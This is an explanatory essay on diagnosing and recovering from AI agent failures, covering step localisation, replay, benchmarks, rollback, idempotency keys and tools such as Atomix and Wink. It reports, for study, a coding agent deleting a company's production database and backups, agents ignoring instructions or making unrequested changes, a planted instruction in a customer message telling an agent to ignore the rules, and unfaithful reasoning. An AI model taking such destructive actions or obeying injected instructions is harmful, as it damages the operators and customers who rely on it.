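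To test Variant A, the investigator replaces the return at step 3 with the current rule and reruns the later steps perhaps 20 times, using a dummy payment service. If the agent now refuses the refund nearly every time but still pays in replays with the old rule, the outdated rule caused the refund. In Variant B, the return is already correct, so she reruns step 4 instead. If the model applies the correct limit in 18 of 20 attempts, the original error was an occasional slip. If it does so in only 2, the model routinely misreads this policy text. For Variant C, she needs a dummy service that accepts the payment but doesn't reply, to see whether the system pays twice.

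Redrawing a step can mislead the investigator because it also redraws every later decision. If she redraws step 2 in Variant B, the run may succeed only because step 4 happens to go better, and step 2 will look like a cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still measurably changes the outcome. In Variant A, that would be the guardrail, which matches the point of no return. Redrawing can't single out step 3 there, because the model's query was fine and repeating it returns the same outdated rule. To expose step 3, the investigator has to replace the return itself.

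Variant A also took two faults, an outdated rule and a guardrail that missed it. Correcting either would have prevented the payment, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over the different orders in which the faults could be added. Suppose the policy search returns the old rule in 30% of runs, and the guardrail misses a wrong refund in 30%. The chance of a wrong payment is then:

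- 9% if both are left to chance (0.3 × 0.3)
- 30% if one fault is certain and the other is left to chance
- 100% if both faults are certain

Whichever fault is made certain first adds 21 percentage points, and the other then adds 70. Either could come first, so each fault is assigned the average, 45.5 points. On an artificial case with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. This confirms the arithmetic, but Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers and excluded real tools with side effects.

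### Recorded or live tool returns

During a replay, the agent's tool calls still need responses. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses recorded results up to the step under test, then switches to the live model and live tools. An investigator could also keep using recorded results after that step, which is inexpensive and can't send real money. But once the agent does something new, the recording may not contain a matching result. If the corrected policy leads the agent to ask for a photo of the headset, the log contains no photo. A crude replay that returned the next saved result instead would give the agent a confirmation for a payment it hadn't requested.

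*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly recordings of agent runs go out of date. Gonuguntla interrupted runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the environment, and let a different model continue. When she switched models early in the run, about three quarters of the runs took a different action immediately, and only 3% to 8% of the later recorded steps still applied. Both models were small, and switching models is a bigger change than correcting one tool return, so these figures don't carry over directly to debugging. Smaller changes can also have large effects. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options, and at the next step the altered run chose the same action as the original in only about a quarter of cases.

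Live tools can respond to new requests, but only with today's data. If a colleague has since corrected the policy store, a rerun of Variant A will refuse the refund, and the original failure will look random. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists the changing state of outside services as one reason nobody can faithfully repeat an earlier run. If a rerun did issue the refund, a live payment tool would also pay the customer again.

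Whichever returns she uses, the investigator needs unchanged replays for comparison, because a model can depart from its recorded run even when nothing has been changed. Gonuguntla also let the same model continue from each interruption, at a temperature of zero. One of her two models departed from its recorded run more than 90% of the time, and the other about half the time. If 12 of 20 replays with the corrected rule refuse the refund, but 11 of 20 unchanged replays do too, the test gives almost no evidence about the rule's effect.

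She also has to know that the rebuilt environment matches the original. *Trace2Eval* (2026) repeats the original tool calls and checks whether they give the recorded results. That's a sensible first test, but an environment can pass it and still differ from the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. Only 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. That number rose to 68 when they reset the random-number generator before each interaction.

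Most mismatches were harmless differences in the printed expiry times of login tokens. In four runs, however, the printed output and the verdict matched but the database contents differed. In another case the database rows also matched, but the same next request produced different rows because the random-number generators were in different states. Someone investigating a refund would therefore need to compare the account balances as well as the messages on the screen.

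*ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a correction can work without being made where the failure originated. In Variant A, blocking the payment at step 5 prevents the failure but leaves the outdated rule in the store.

### Does the written reasoning show the real cause?

The sentence at step 4, "Day 21 is within the 30-day limit", can be inaccurate, because the limit for opened goods is 14 days. It can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what led the model to pay. Suppose the customer was furious, and the model would have approved the refund whatever the policy said. It could still have written the same sentence. A team that believed the sentence would reword the policy, and the next furious customer would still get a refund.

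The investigator can check the sentence's accuracy against the return at step 3, but she can't tell from reading it whether it faithfully reports why the model acted, because the model under investigation wrote it. AgentRx has the same limitation. Its judge identifies a misread tool output by checking whether the agent's stated or implied reasoning contradicts the tool's result. This can reveal bad reasoning, but not whether that reasoning drove the action.

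Replay can partly test this. The investigator edits the sentence to give the 14-day limit, changes nothing else, and runs the agent from there. If it still pays, the payment didn't depend on that sentence. If it refuses, the sentence had some influence, though other things may have too. She can then undo the edit, replace the furious message with a polite one, and let the model reason afresh. If the agent pays in 15 of 20 runs after the furious message and in 1 of 20 after the polite one, the tone affected the decision, and reasoning that never mentions tone leaves out a cause.

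This is a reason to test the model's inputs as well as its outputs. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. Redrawing the steps identifies the decision that committed the agent to the refund, but the instruction is in the input to that decision. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that output-only logs may include snippets of reasoning but still lack the inputs behind each decision.

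Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its internals, for example with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to find out which of them change the behaviour. This needs two closely matched runs, one with the fault and one without, and such pairs are rare with agents. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, removing the chosen option made the model invent a page element in only 38% of cases, and the paired runs soon diverged too much to compare. Companies that use a closed model can't try this, so they have to treat its written reasoning as a possible explanation and test it without access to the internals.

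## How often does localisation find the right step?

Reading logs and replaying runs take time, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the faulty step by itself. Zhang and colleagues published an early benchmark, Who&When, in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run.

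The runs fall into two groups. In 126 of them, software had assembled a team of agents for each question, and no run has more than 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- **All-at-once:** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
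- **Step-by-step:** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

The table averages the results over both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
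| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. All-at-once was best at naming the agent but worse than a random guess at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models needing the whole conversation to assign responsibility but struggling to pick one detail out of a long text. They also tried using all-at-once to choose the agent and then step-by-step to search only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One runs, this combination raised step accuracy to 12% but used almost nine times as many tokens as all-at-once. For logs of more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero with all three basic methods.

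### Newer models on the same runs

Newer models find the right step much more often. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o had found it in at most 26% and 9%, respectively.

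The percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 63 and 28 runs. A single run changes the Magentic-One figure by almost four points, so the ranking of the five models means little. The improvement over GPT-4o is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Naming the agent is still much easier than naming the step. On the Magentic-One runs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Accuracy at naming the agent is of no use for a system with only one agent, like the refund agent.

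### Planted faults are easier to find

Natural failures are slow to label, so many researchers plant faults in runs instead. This gives them thousands of examples with known answers, but it makes localisation easier.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures. The program represents each log entry by the words and word fragments it contains, and learns to rank entries by comparing the faulty one with the others from the same run. Duan and colleagues tested it and Qwen2.5-14B, a language model not trained on the labels, on three benchmarks: Who&When Pro, which contains planted faults; CatchBench, which reuses 126 natural failures from Who&When; and TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of natural failures with full traces.

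| Benchmark | Failures | Entries per run | Random guess | Qwen2.5-14B | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | 6 | 31.1% | 62.3% | 88.5% |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | 9 | 11.9% | 18.3% | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27 | 8.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |

Longer runs explain some of the drop, but CatchBench's runs have only about three more entries than Who&When Pro's, while RecordRoute's accuracy is 51 points lower on CatchBench. RecordRoute also had far fewer labelled failures to learn from on CatchBench, but the accuracy of Qwen, which learned from none, still fell by 44 points.

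Planted faults may also leave a recognisable pattern in the text. On Who&When Pro, RecordRoute still found 87% of them after the researchers had hidden the content words. When they tested it on agent software that was absent from its training data, it found 49% of the faults, the same as always choosing the last step. (It did beat that rule, by 55% to 29%, when each kind of software counted equally.)

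After choosing an entry, RecordRoute classifies the error from that entry alone. The agent, step and error type were all correct in 77.5% of the Who&When Pro runs, compared with 69.3% when RecordRoute used the full trace to classify the error at the same chosen steps. Duan and colleagues argue that a full trace mixes the error with its consequences. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that full traces help, because they measured how well a model finds the step. A single entry can also be too little to classify an error, as with step 4 of the refund example, which reads the same in Variants A and B.

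A planted fault's position can also make it easy to find. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reports 94.9% accuracy on 550 synthetic failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. Like STRACE, the method works backwards from the visible error, but it scores the candidate steps without calling a language model. It reaches 87.3% using only its position scores, but 28.7% using only its scores for the text of the steps. Wang planted 60% of the faults at step 2 or 3, in runs of 8 to 15 actions.

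AgentTrace found 93% of the faults planted at step 7 or later, so it does more than pick an early step. But its position scores include the distance from the visible error, which may be just as predictable in runs built from templates. Wang argues that early planning mistakes shape everything that follows in many deployed systems. That may be true of some, but in *SearchAuditor*'s collection of natural failures from search agents, 46% of the critical errors came in the final third of the run.

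### Exact steps, near misses and disputed labels

The scoring rule can matter as much as the method. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which turns a trace into a graph of reasoning and action steps. A language model then checks for ten types of failure, such as a tool call that contradicts the reasoning before it, and a last model call chooses the failure that best explains the bad result.

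Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on AgentErrata, 303 runs that had succeeded until the researchers planted faults in them. AgentScope placed the fault within three steps of its true location in 54.1% of runs, compared with 18.8% for the all-at-once method and 13.2% for step-by-step. All three methods used GPT-5.1 and were not given the correct answer to the task. AgentScope identified the exact step in 31.4% of runs.

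A tolerance of three steps is strict in a run of 100 steps but very generous in a short one. In the eight-step refund run, where the error is at step 4, a tool would count as correct if it named any step from 1 to 7. On the short runs in Who&When, the same tolerance raised the accuracy of all-at-once prompting with GPT-5.1 from 21% to 79%.

On the Magentic-One runs, AgentScope no longer came first. With GPT-5.1 and no reference answer, step-by-step prompting found 24.1% of the exact steps and AgentScope found 22.4%. When answers within three steps of the labelled one also counted, the gap widened to 44.8% against 29.3%. Bi and colleagues attribute this to Who&When's labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. That's plausible, since different definitions of the responsible step can pick out different steps. But AgentErrata also favours AgentScope,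 because the same list of failure types guided the planting of its errors and defines AgentScope's checks.

The labels are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled them through discussion. If two steps are defensible but only one is labelled, a tool that chooses the other counts as wrong.

Access to the correct answer also raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on the short Who&When runs from 15% to 26%. Developers often have the answers to their test tasks, but a company investigating a customer's complaint may not.

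These differences make a single ranking of the tools misleading. AgentTrace's 94.9% and RecordRoute's 27.1% both measure how often the tool found the exact faulty step, but AgentTrace searched short template runs for planted faults, while RecordRoute searched much longer runs for faults that occurred naturally. A fair comparison requires the same runs, labels and scoring rule.

### Long search runs

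*SearchAuditor* comes close to such a comparison for one kind of agent. It collected 1,243 natural failures from eight open-weight models that searched the web to answer hard questions. The runs average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, three quarters of which are tool returns. The agents rarely stopped after going wrong, and made an average of about 17 more tool calls after the critical step.

The system audits each run in three ways. One audit covers the run as a whole. Another identifies the conditions in the question that the agent never verified, and traces each one back to the decision where the agent should have verified it. The third works forwards to find the earliest decision that put the run on a failing path. A final model call compares the three reports with the original messages and chooses a step. On a sample of 300 runs, a simple vote among the reports lowered exact-step accuracy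 from 49% to 44%.

With GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark, *SearchAuditor* found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the range annotators marked as acceptable in 58.7%. All-at-once prompting with the same model reached 38.3% and 51.9%, so much of the performance comes from the model rather than from *SearchAuditor*'s more elaborate procedure.

The same benchmark also tests whether AgentRx's results carry over to other agents. Microsoft reported that AgentRx improved localisation by 23.6 percentage points over prompting on 115 annotated failures from its own benchmark. *SearchAuditor* adapted AgentRx to search runs. The adapted version beat the best prompting method by about three points with each of two models, but lost by two points with GPT-5.5. Open web searches offer few constraints for AgentRx to check.

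Even 45% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only failures whose critical error an annotator could identify from the log. A single annotator labelled each run after a language model had suggested where to look, and those suggestions may have moved some labels closer to what a model would choose.

### Failures with several errors

All these tests require a tool to identify one step, although many failed runs contain several related errors. A tool that identified only the outdated rule in Variant A would leave the faulty guardrail in place.

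*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tries to find all the errors in a run. It first uses counts to find which types of error tend to precede others and make them more likely. To test some of these links, a language model corrects the earlier error and continues the run using the recorded tool returns. If the later error then disappears often enough, EDGE keeps the link as validated. In one benchmark, for example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to handle the context.

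EDGE then uses these links to examine new runs. A model lists the errors it finds, and a second call checks for the types that those errors tend to cause. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on general assistant tasks, this raised the F1 score for detecting error types, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. The share of errors for which the model got both the type and the location right rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. On software tasks, that share rose from 1.4% to 2.0%.

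The main test used the runs from which EDGE had learned its links, but detection scores also rose on runs that Hou and colleagues had set aside. EDGE can therefore help a team decide which other errors to look for, but it gives little help in locating them.

### Information that models don't express

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models miss the faulty step because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it in their answers. They trained linear probes for each of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. These probes are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a log.

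The probes found the step more often than prompting did for all seven models, on both the short and the Magentic-One runs. With Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found 14% of the steps in the short runs and 7% in the Magentic-One runs. The probe found 48% and 29%.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the model's answer. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that determine which earlier text influences the next word. The researchers identified one group of heads that focus on the faulty step and another group that strongly affect the answer. While the model was running, they passed the step that the first group focused on to the second group. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers to 30% on the short runs and 11% on the Magentic-One runs.

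The results suggest that small models contain useful information that prompting doesn't bring out. However, the probes were trained on Who&When's labels and the prompted models weren't, so some of the gap may come from patterns in the dataset, such as where errors usually occur. A team can't use probes on a closed model, but it can get about the same accuracy on the short runs by prompting a larger model.

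### Does correcting the suspected step rescue the run?

Matching an expert's label doesn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. DoVer, a debugging system by Ma and colleagues (2026), therefore uses interventions to verify its hypotheses about a failure.

*SearchAuditor* measured how many runs this can save. It gave two agents, Kimi-K2.6 and the smaller Quest-35B, 335 questions about recently published facts. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed the failed runs without seeing the correct answers. *SearchAuditor* kept each run up to the suspected step, added the suggested repair as a message, and let the agent continue. For comparison, it also tried restarting each task without advice and adding a generic hint to reconsider at the suspected step.

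| Intervention | Kimi-K2.6: rescued of 213 failures | Quest-35B: rescued of 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start without advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Generic hint at *SearchAuditor*'s step | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| All-at-once diagnosis and repair | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| AgentRx diagnosis and repair | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| *SearchAuditor* diagnosis and repair | 17.4% | 10.3% |

*SearchAuditor* rescued 37 of Kimi's 213 failed runs, compared with 20 for a fresh start. Advice from a stronger model can't fully explain the gain, because GPT-5.5 also produced the all-at-once repairs, which rescued only nine runs. The results with the generic hint show that intervening at the right step wasn't enough to explain it either.

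For Kimi, the other three interventions did worse than restarting from scratch. The researchers think this is because a resumed run keeps the faulty reasoning, and an agent given poor advice doesn't abandon it. A team that wants to resume failed runs automatically should therefore compare the results with a plain restart, which needs no diagnosis.

These rescue rates don't directly measure how often the diagnosis was right. An agent can receive a correct diagnosis and then make a new mistake, and some runs would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

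### A shortlist or a verdict

On natural failures, the best methods and models find the exact step about a quarter to half of the time. If a team let a tool with 40% accuracy choose what to edit after each of 100 failures, about 60 of those edits would start from the wrong step. Some might still help, because a nearby step can involve the same component, but others would change a prompt or tool that was working.

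The same tools are more useful when they give a ranked shortlist instead of a single answer. On CatchBench, RecordRoute's first choice was right in 37% of runs, but its top three included the labelled step in 78%. Those runs had only about nine steps, so three random choices would have included it 35% of the time. In a run of 70 steps, a shortlist of three would save far more reading but would probably miss the fault more often.

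The person who checks the shortlist can then replay the one or two most likely causes. In the refund example, a shortlist of steps 3, 4 and 5 would be enough for both Variant A and Variant B.

Unreliable diagnoses can also be useful when counted together. All three of Zhang and colleagues' prompting methods made many mistakes on individual runs, but each correctly identified the Magentic-One agent responsible for the most failures. A team could count diagnoses over a few hundred failures to decide which component to examine first. This works only if the mistakes aren't skewed in one direction. In both examples that Wang describes in detail, GPT-4 wrongly picked a later step to which the error had spread. If a judge did this regularly, the team would keep examining the guardrail and the payment tool while the policy store stayed out of date.

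A team can act on a single verdict when a mistake would do little harm, such as when deciding where to resume a web search that has changed nothing outside the agent. If acting on the verdict means editing the policy store that every later refund depends on, someone should check the suspected entry first.

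## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

How much the shop can undo after finding the faulty step depends on what the agent did. Suppose the refund agent applied the superseded rule overnight. By morning it had paid 40 refunds that weren't due, marked the orders as closed, and emailed the customers, with another customer's invoice attached to one of the emails.

An action is reversible if the shop can restore the exact previous state, compensable if a second action can offset the first, and irreversible if neither is possible.

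| What the agent did | Kind | What the shop can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked orders as closed | Reversible | Restore the old status from a backup or log | Nothing, if nobody acted on the wrong status |
| Paid refunds | Compensable | Ask for the money back | Fees, complaints and some refusals |
| Told customers a refund was due | Compensable | Send a correction | Customers have read the first email |
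| Sent someone's invoice to a stranger | Irreversible | Ask for its deletion and warn the person affected | The stranger has seen the data |

Whether and how an action can be undone can depend on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists somewhere else, and a shop can simply cancel a payment that its bank hasn't processed yet.

The order of work matters too, because an agent that is still running can add new damage during the cleanup:

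1. **Stop** the agent, along with its scheduled retries and any other agents it started.
2. **Contain** the damage by revoking the agent's access, holding queued payments and emails, and preserving the log.
3. **Establish the true state of the world** from the bank, the order database and the mail server. The agent's log may show 40 refunds and the bank 41.
4. **Undo or compensate**, starting with the latest action wherever later actions depend on earlier ones.
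5. **Resume** with an accurate account of what happened, and only once the old rule can't mislead the agent again.

### Checkpoints and a deleted database

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning to it. The harness saves a checkpoint before a risky step. If the step goes wrong, the harness loads the checkpoint and discards all later changes. Rollback works well for a coding agent that edits files in its own workspace.

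Rollback works less well once the agent has changed something elsewhere. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rollback can restore the agent's memory but can't undo an email or a booking. An agent that returns to a point before a payment has no record of having paid, so it may pay again. Rolling back a shared database can also erase valid changes. If the shop restores the 9 o'clock copy at 11 o'clock, it loses two hours of genuine orders unless it can replay them from a log.

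A backup also has to survive the action it is meant to reverse. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), reported on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the agent's access tokens let it reach production from the test environment.

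Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand because Railway had at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway later restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Presumably the policy hadn't covered the agent's call.

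When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. Like any explanation a model writes, the confession doesn't establish why the agent made the call. PocketOS also couldn't learn from it whether the data still existed. Only the provider could check, and its first answer was wrong.

### Retrying without acting twice

In Variant C of the refund example, the first payment request timed out and the repeat paid the customer again. An idempotency key prevents this. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the key gives a payment that property:

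1. Before the first request, the harness creates a key for the intended refund, such as "order 8123, headset, refund".
2. It sends the key with the request, and the payment service stores the key with the result.
3. If no reply arrives, the harness repeats the request with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result instead of paying again.

The key has to identify the intended refund, not the attempt. If the harness creates a new key for every tool call, a model that retries will still pay the customer twice. If the key is too broad, such as the customer's name alone, the service will treat a second, legitimate refund as a repeat.

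Some services don't support keys. The shop can then keep its own list of payments it has made, but if its software crashes after making a payment and before recording it, the shop has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

### Atomix: compensate what has happened, delay what can't be undone

A compensating transaction is a second action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel reservation after the flight booking fails. This can't help with an email that has already gone out, so Atomix combines compensation with delay. It sits between the agent and its tools, and an adapter, a small piece of code for each tool, sorts the calls into kinds:

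- **Reversible** calls run immediately. Atomix includes actions with a compensation here, such as refundable bookings.
- **Bufferable** calls, such as writing a local file, wait in a staging area.
- **Irreversible** calls, such as emails and transfers, wait too. The agent receives a message that the call is in the queue.

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately, but Atomix holds the email. When every call has returned, the software that coordinates the agent seals the group so that nothing can be added to it. If all is well, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

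Before releasing anything, Atomix also checks for conflicts with other agents. Each group of calls T has a number e(T) that fixes its place in the order of work. Each resource r, such as a customer's order, has a counter called a frontier, which rises only when earlier work on that resource has finished. T may settle only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

Suppose one agent is cancelling order 8123 (number 7) while another is changing its delivery address (number 8). The address change has to wait for the cancellation. If the cancellation has altered the order since the second agent read it, Atomix aborts the address change and tries again with the current data.

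None of this shows that an action is correct. In Variant A, Atomix would still release the wrong refund on schedule. A company can add its own final check before release, and the shop would need one that compares the refund with the policy in force.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on 30 online-shop tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They made each tool call fail with a probability of 10% or 30%, and counted a run as a clean success only if it completed the task without duplicates or leftover effects. In a separate test, they used runs that should have ended without sending an email, for reasons such as a tool failure or outdated data, and counted how many sent it anyway.

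| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Wrong emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Compensation only | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Atomix does about as well as checkpoint and replay on task success, with a difference of one task (17 against 16) at 30% faults. They differ clearly on the email test, because replaying a run can send the email again. Like Atomix, two other methods sent no wrong emails, but they required 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

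A harder test combined faults with four agents competing for two orders. With 30% faults, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 25% for checkpoint and replay. Three other methods reached 62% or 63%, a statistically insignificant difference from Atomix, but each had a drawback, such as longer waits or rejected work. The researchers compared Atomix with their own simplified versions of all these methods.

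Atomix depends heavily on correct tool labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix let 300 of the 500 wrong emails through. It also can't control a call that bypasses its adapters, such as a direct request to a cloud provider. If a group contains two irreversible actions and the first succeeds but the second fails, Atomix can only record that the first took effect.

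### Cleaning the history while the error remains

Before an agent resumes after a mistake, someone has to decide how much of the mistake to leave in its context. Deleting it may keep a wrong sentence from misleading every later step. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a mistake is removed from the agent's history but its effects remain in the world.

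Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and committing them. The researchers froze 319 runs two thirds of the way through, after the agent had committed a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from four versions of the history, making 2,552 continuations. Every continuation started with the wrong value still in the grid. The score is the share of the next few empty or wrong slots (usually three) that held correct values at the end.

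| History the model received | Correct slots |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note without useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note naming the error and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had already entered the right value | 43.7% |

The true note raised the score by 15.2 points over the empty note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). The rewritten history lowered the score by 6.4 points compared with no edit (4.0 to 8.9), even though it contained the same correct value.

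One explanation is that the model treats its history as a list of remaining work and doesn't return to a slot marked as done. That can't explain all of the loss, because about two thirds of it fell on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. The edits also differed in their apparent source as well as their truth. The note appeared as a message from the user and the rewritten value as the agent's own action, and models may treat the two differently. Also, 71% of the continuations used up their limit of 24 steps.

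The second experiment changed the database as well as the history. The researchers froze 65 runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, just after the agent had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the history reported that the write had succeeded and whether the database contained it. The same two models produced 1,040 continuations, and the table shows the share that completed the whole task.

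| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Write is present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A report of success led to a 17-point loss when it was false and a 10-point gain when it was true. The difference, about 27 points, was also clearly positive in six of the eight models eventually tested by the study's stricter standard, and in seven by the usual one. False reports of failure also did damage. When the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message also said explicitly that no data had changed, which may explain part of the effect.

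These mismatches arose naturally in AgentCE-Bench, whereas Pakhomov and colleagues created them in AppWorld. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that was recorded as set in the agent's own log.

Removing an error from the context therefore doesn't undo it. If the shop deletes the duplicate payment from the agent's history, the customer still has $480, and the agent has lost its only reason to check. The shop should recover the money first. If it has to resume the agent before then, it is better to leave the mistake in the history and add a true note about it. The experiments tested only single edits, so they don't show how much harm complete systems for condensing histories do in practice.

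### Keeping a correction in force during the run

In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make a failed task succeed on a later attempt without changing the agent or its tools. Their system divides the failed run's trace into cycles of observation, reasoning, action and result, and links the cycles that share information. Two detectors look for unusual cycles, one trained on 21,143 successful runs and one that compares cycles within the same run. A language model then identifies the turning point and writes guidance for the next attempt.

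During that attempt, AgentTether checks the agent after each tool return and before it accepts a text response. It looks for repeated calls, drift from the task and corrective steps that are still missing. If it finds a problem, it adds a reminder to the context. It also keeps a record between attempts of which problems the agent has already fixed.

In tests with Qwen3.7-max on τ-bench, 123 of 261 tasks failed at first. Each method then had up to three further attempts.

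| Help before or during each new attempt | Tasks rescued, of 123 |
|---|---|
| None | 53 (43%) |
| An assessment of the failed result | 48 (39%) |
| The agent's own reflection | 55 (45%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and guidance | 74 (60%) |
| The same, plus reminders during the run | 85 (69%) |

Zhao and colleagues argue that diagnosis alone repairs few runs. They cite an earlier system, PROBE, which was good at naming the type of fault but rescued few runs. AgentTether's results support this less strongly, since guidance given before the run accounts for 21 of the 32 extra rescues. But agents gradually stop following this guidance. In 173 new attempts without reminders, 99% complied right after receiving it, 71% at the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth.

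Reminders can also interfere. In banking, adding them to guidance rescued 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but lost 3 that guidance alone had rescued. Those 3 received an average of 29 interventions, compared with 11 for the 13 successes.

AgentTether has no step that reverses what the failed attempt did. In a live bank, somebody would have to deal with the first attempt's transfers before letting the agent try again.

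Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe Wink, a system at Meta that intervenes while a coding agent is still working. In about 29% of nearly 43,000 sessions, they found misbehaviour such as ignored instructions, endless loops, failed tool calls and changes nobody had requested. Every few steps, a language model reads the trace in the background, and if it detects one of these problems, Wink inserts advice into the agent's context.

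The recovery rate was 91% in sessions with one intervention and 79% in sessions with several. An agent counted as recovered if another language model, reading the next 15 steps, judged that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. Some agents would have corrected themselves anyway, so comparisons with sessions without intervention are more informative. In one such test, Wink detected misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only watched. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens.

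These gains are useful for a system that runs in the background, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the 91% figure. Stopping the behaviour also doesn't reverse its effects. If an agent has edited the wrong files, advice may prevent further edits, but someone still has to restore the files.

### Checking the reasoning before the action

Catching a mistake beforehand would take less work than undoing it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, which audits an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it. The model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, and SAVER picks two that differ in structure. It checks each step for six kinds of fault, such as a missing assumption, a contradiction or an inference without evidence. SAVER then rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. Yuan and colleagues call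 reasoning "faithful" if the available evidence supports it, whether or not it reveals why the model acted.

SAVER's rewriting step cut the average number of faults in a small Llama model's reasoning from 1.56 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%. The same kind of audit guided the rewriting and counted the remaining faults, which favours SAVER. The tests covered only question answering, so they don't show whether SAVER would prevent a harmful payment or deletion.

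It could plausibly help in Variant B, where the agent applies a 30-day limit that contradicts the rule it has just retrieved. In Variant A, the retrieved rule supports the reasoning, so this kind of audit would let the refund through.

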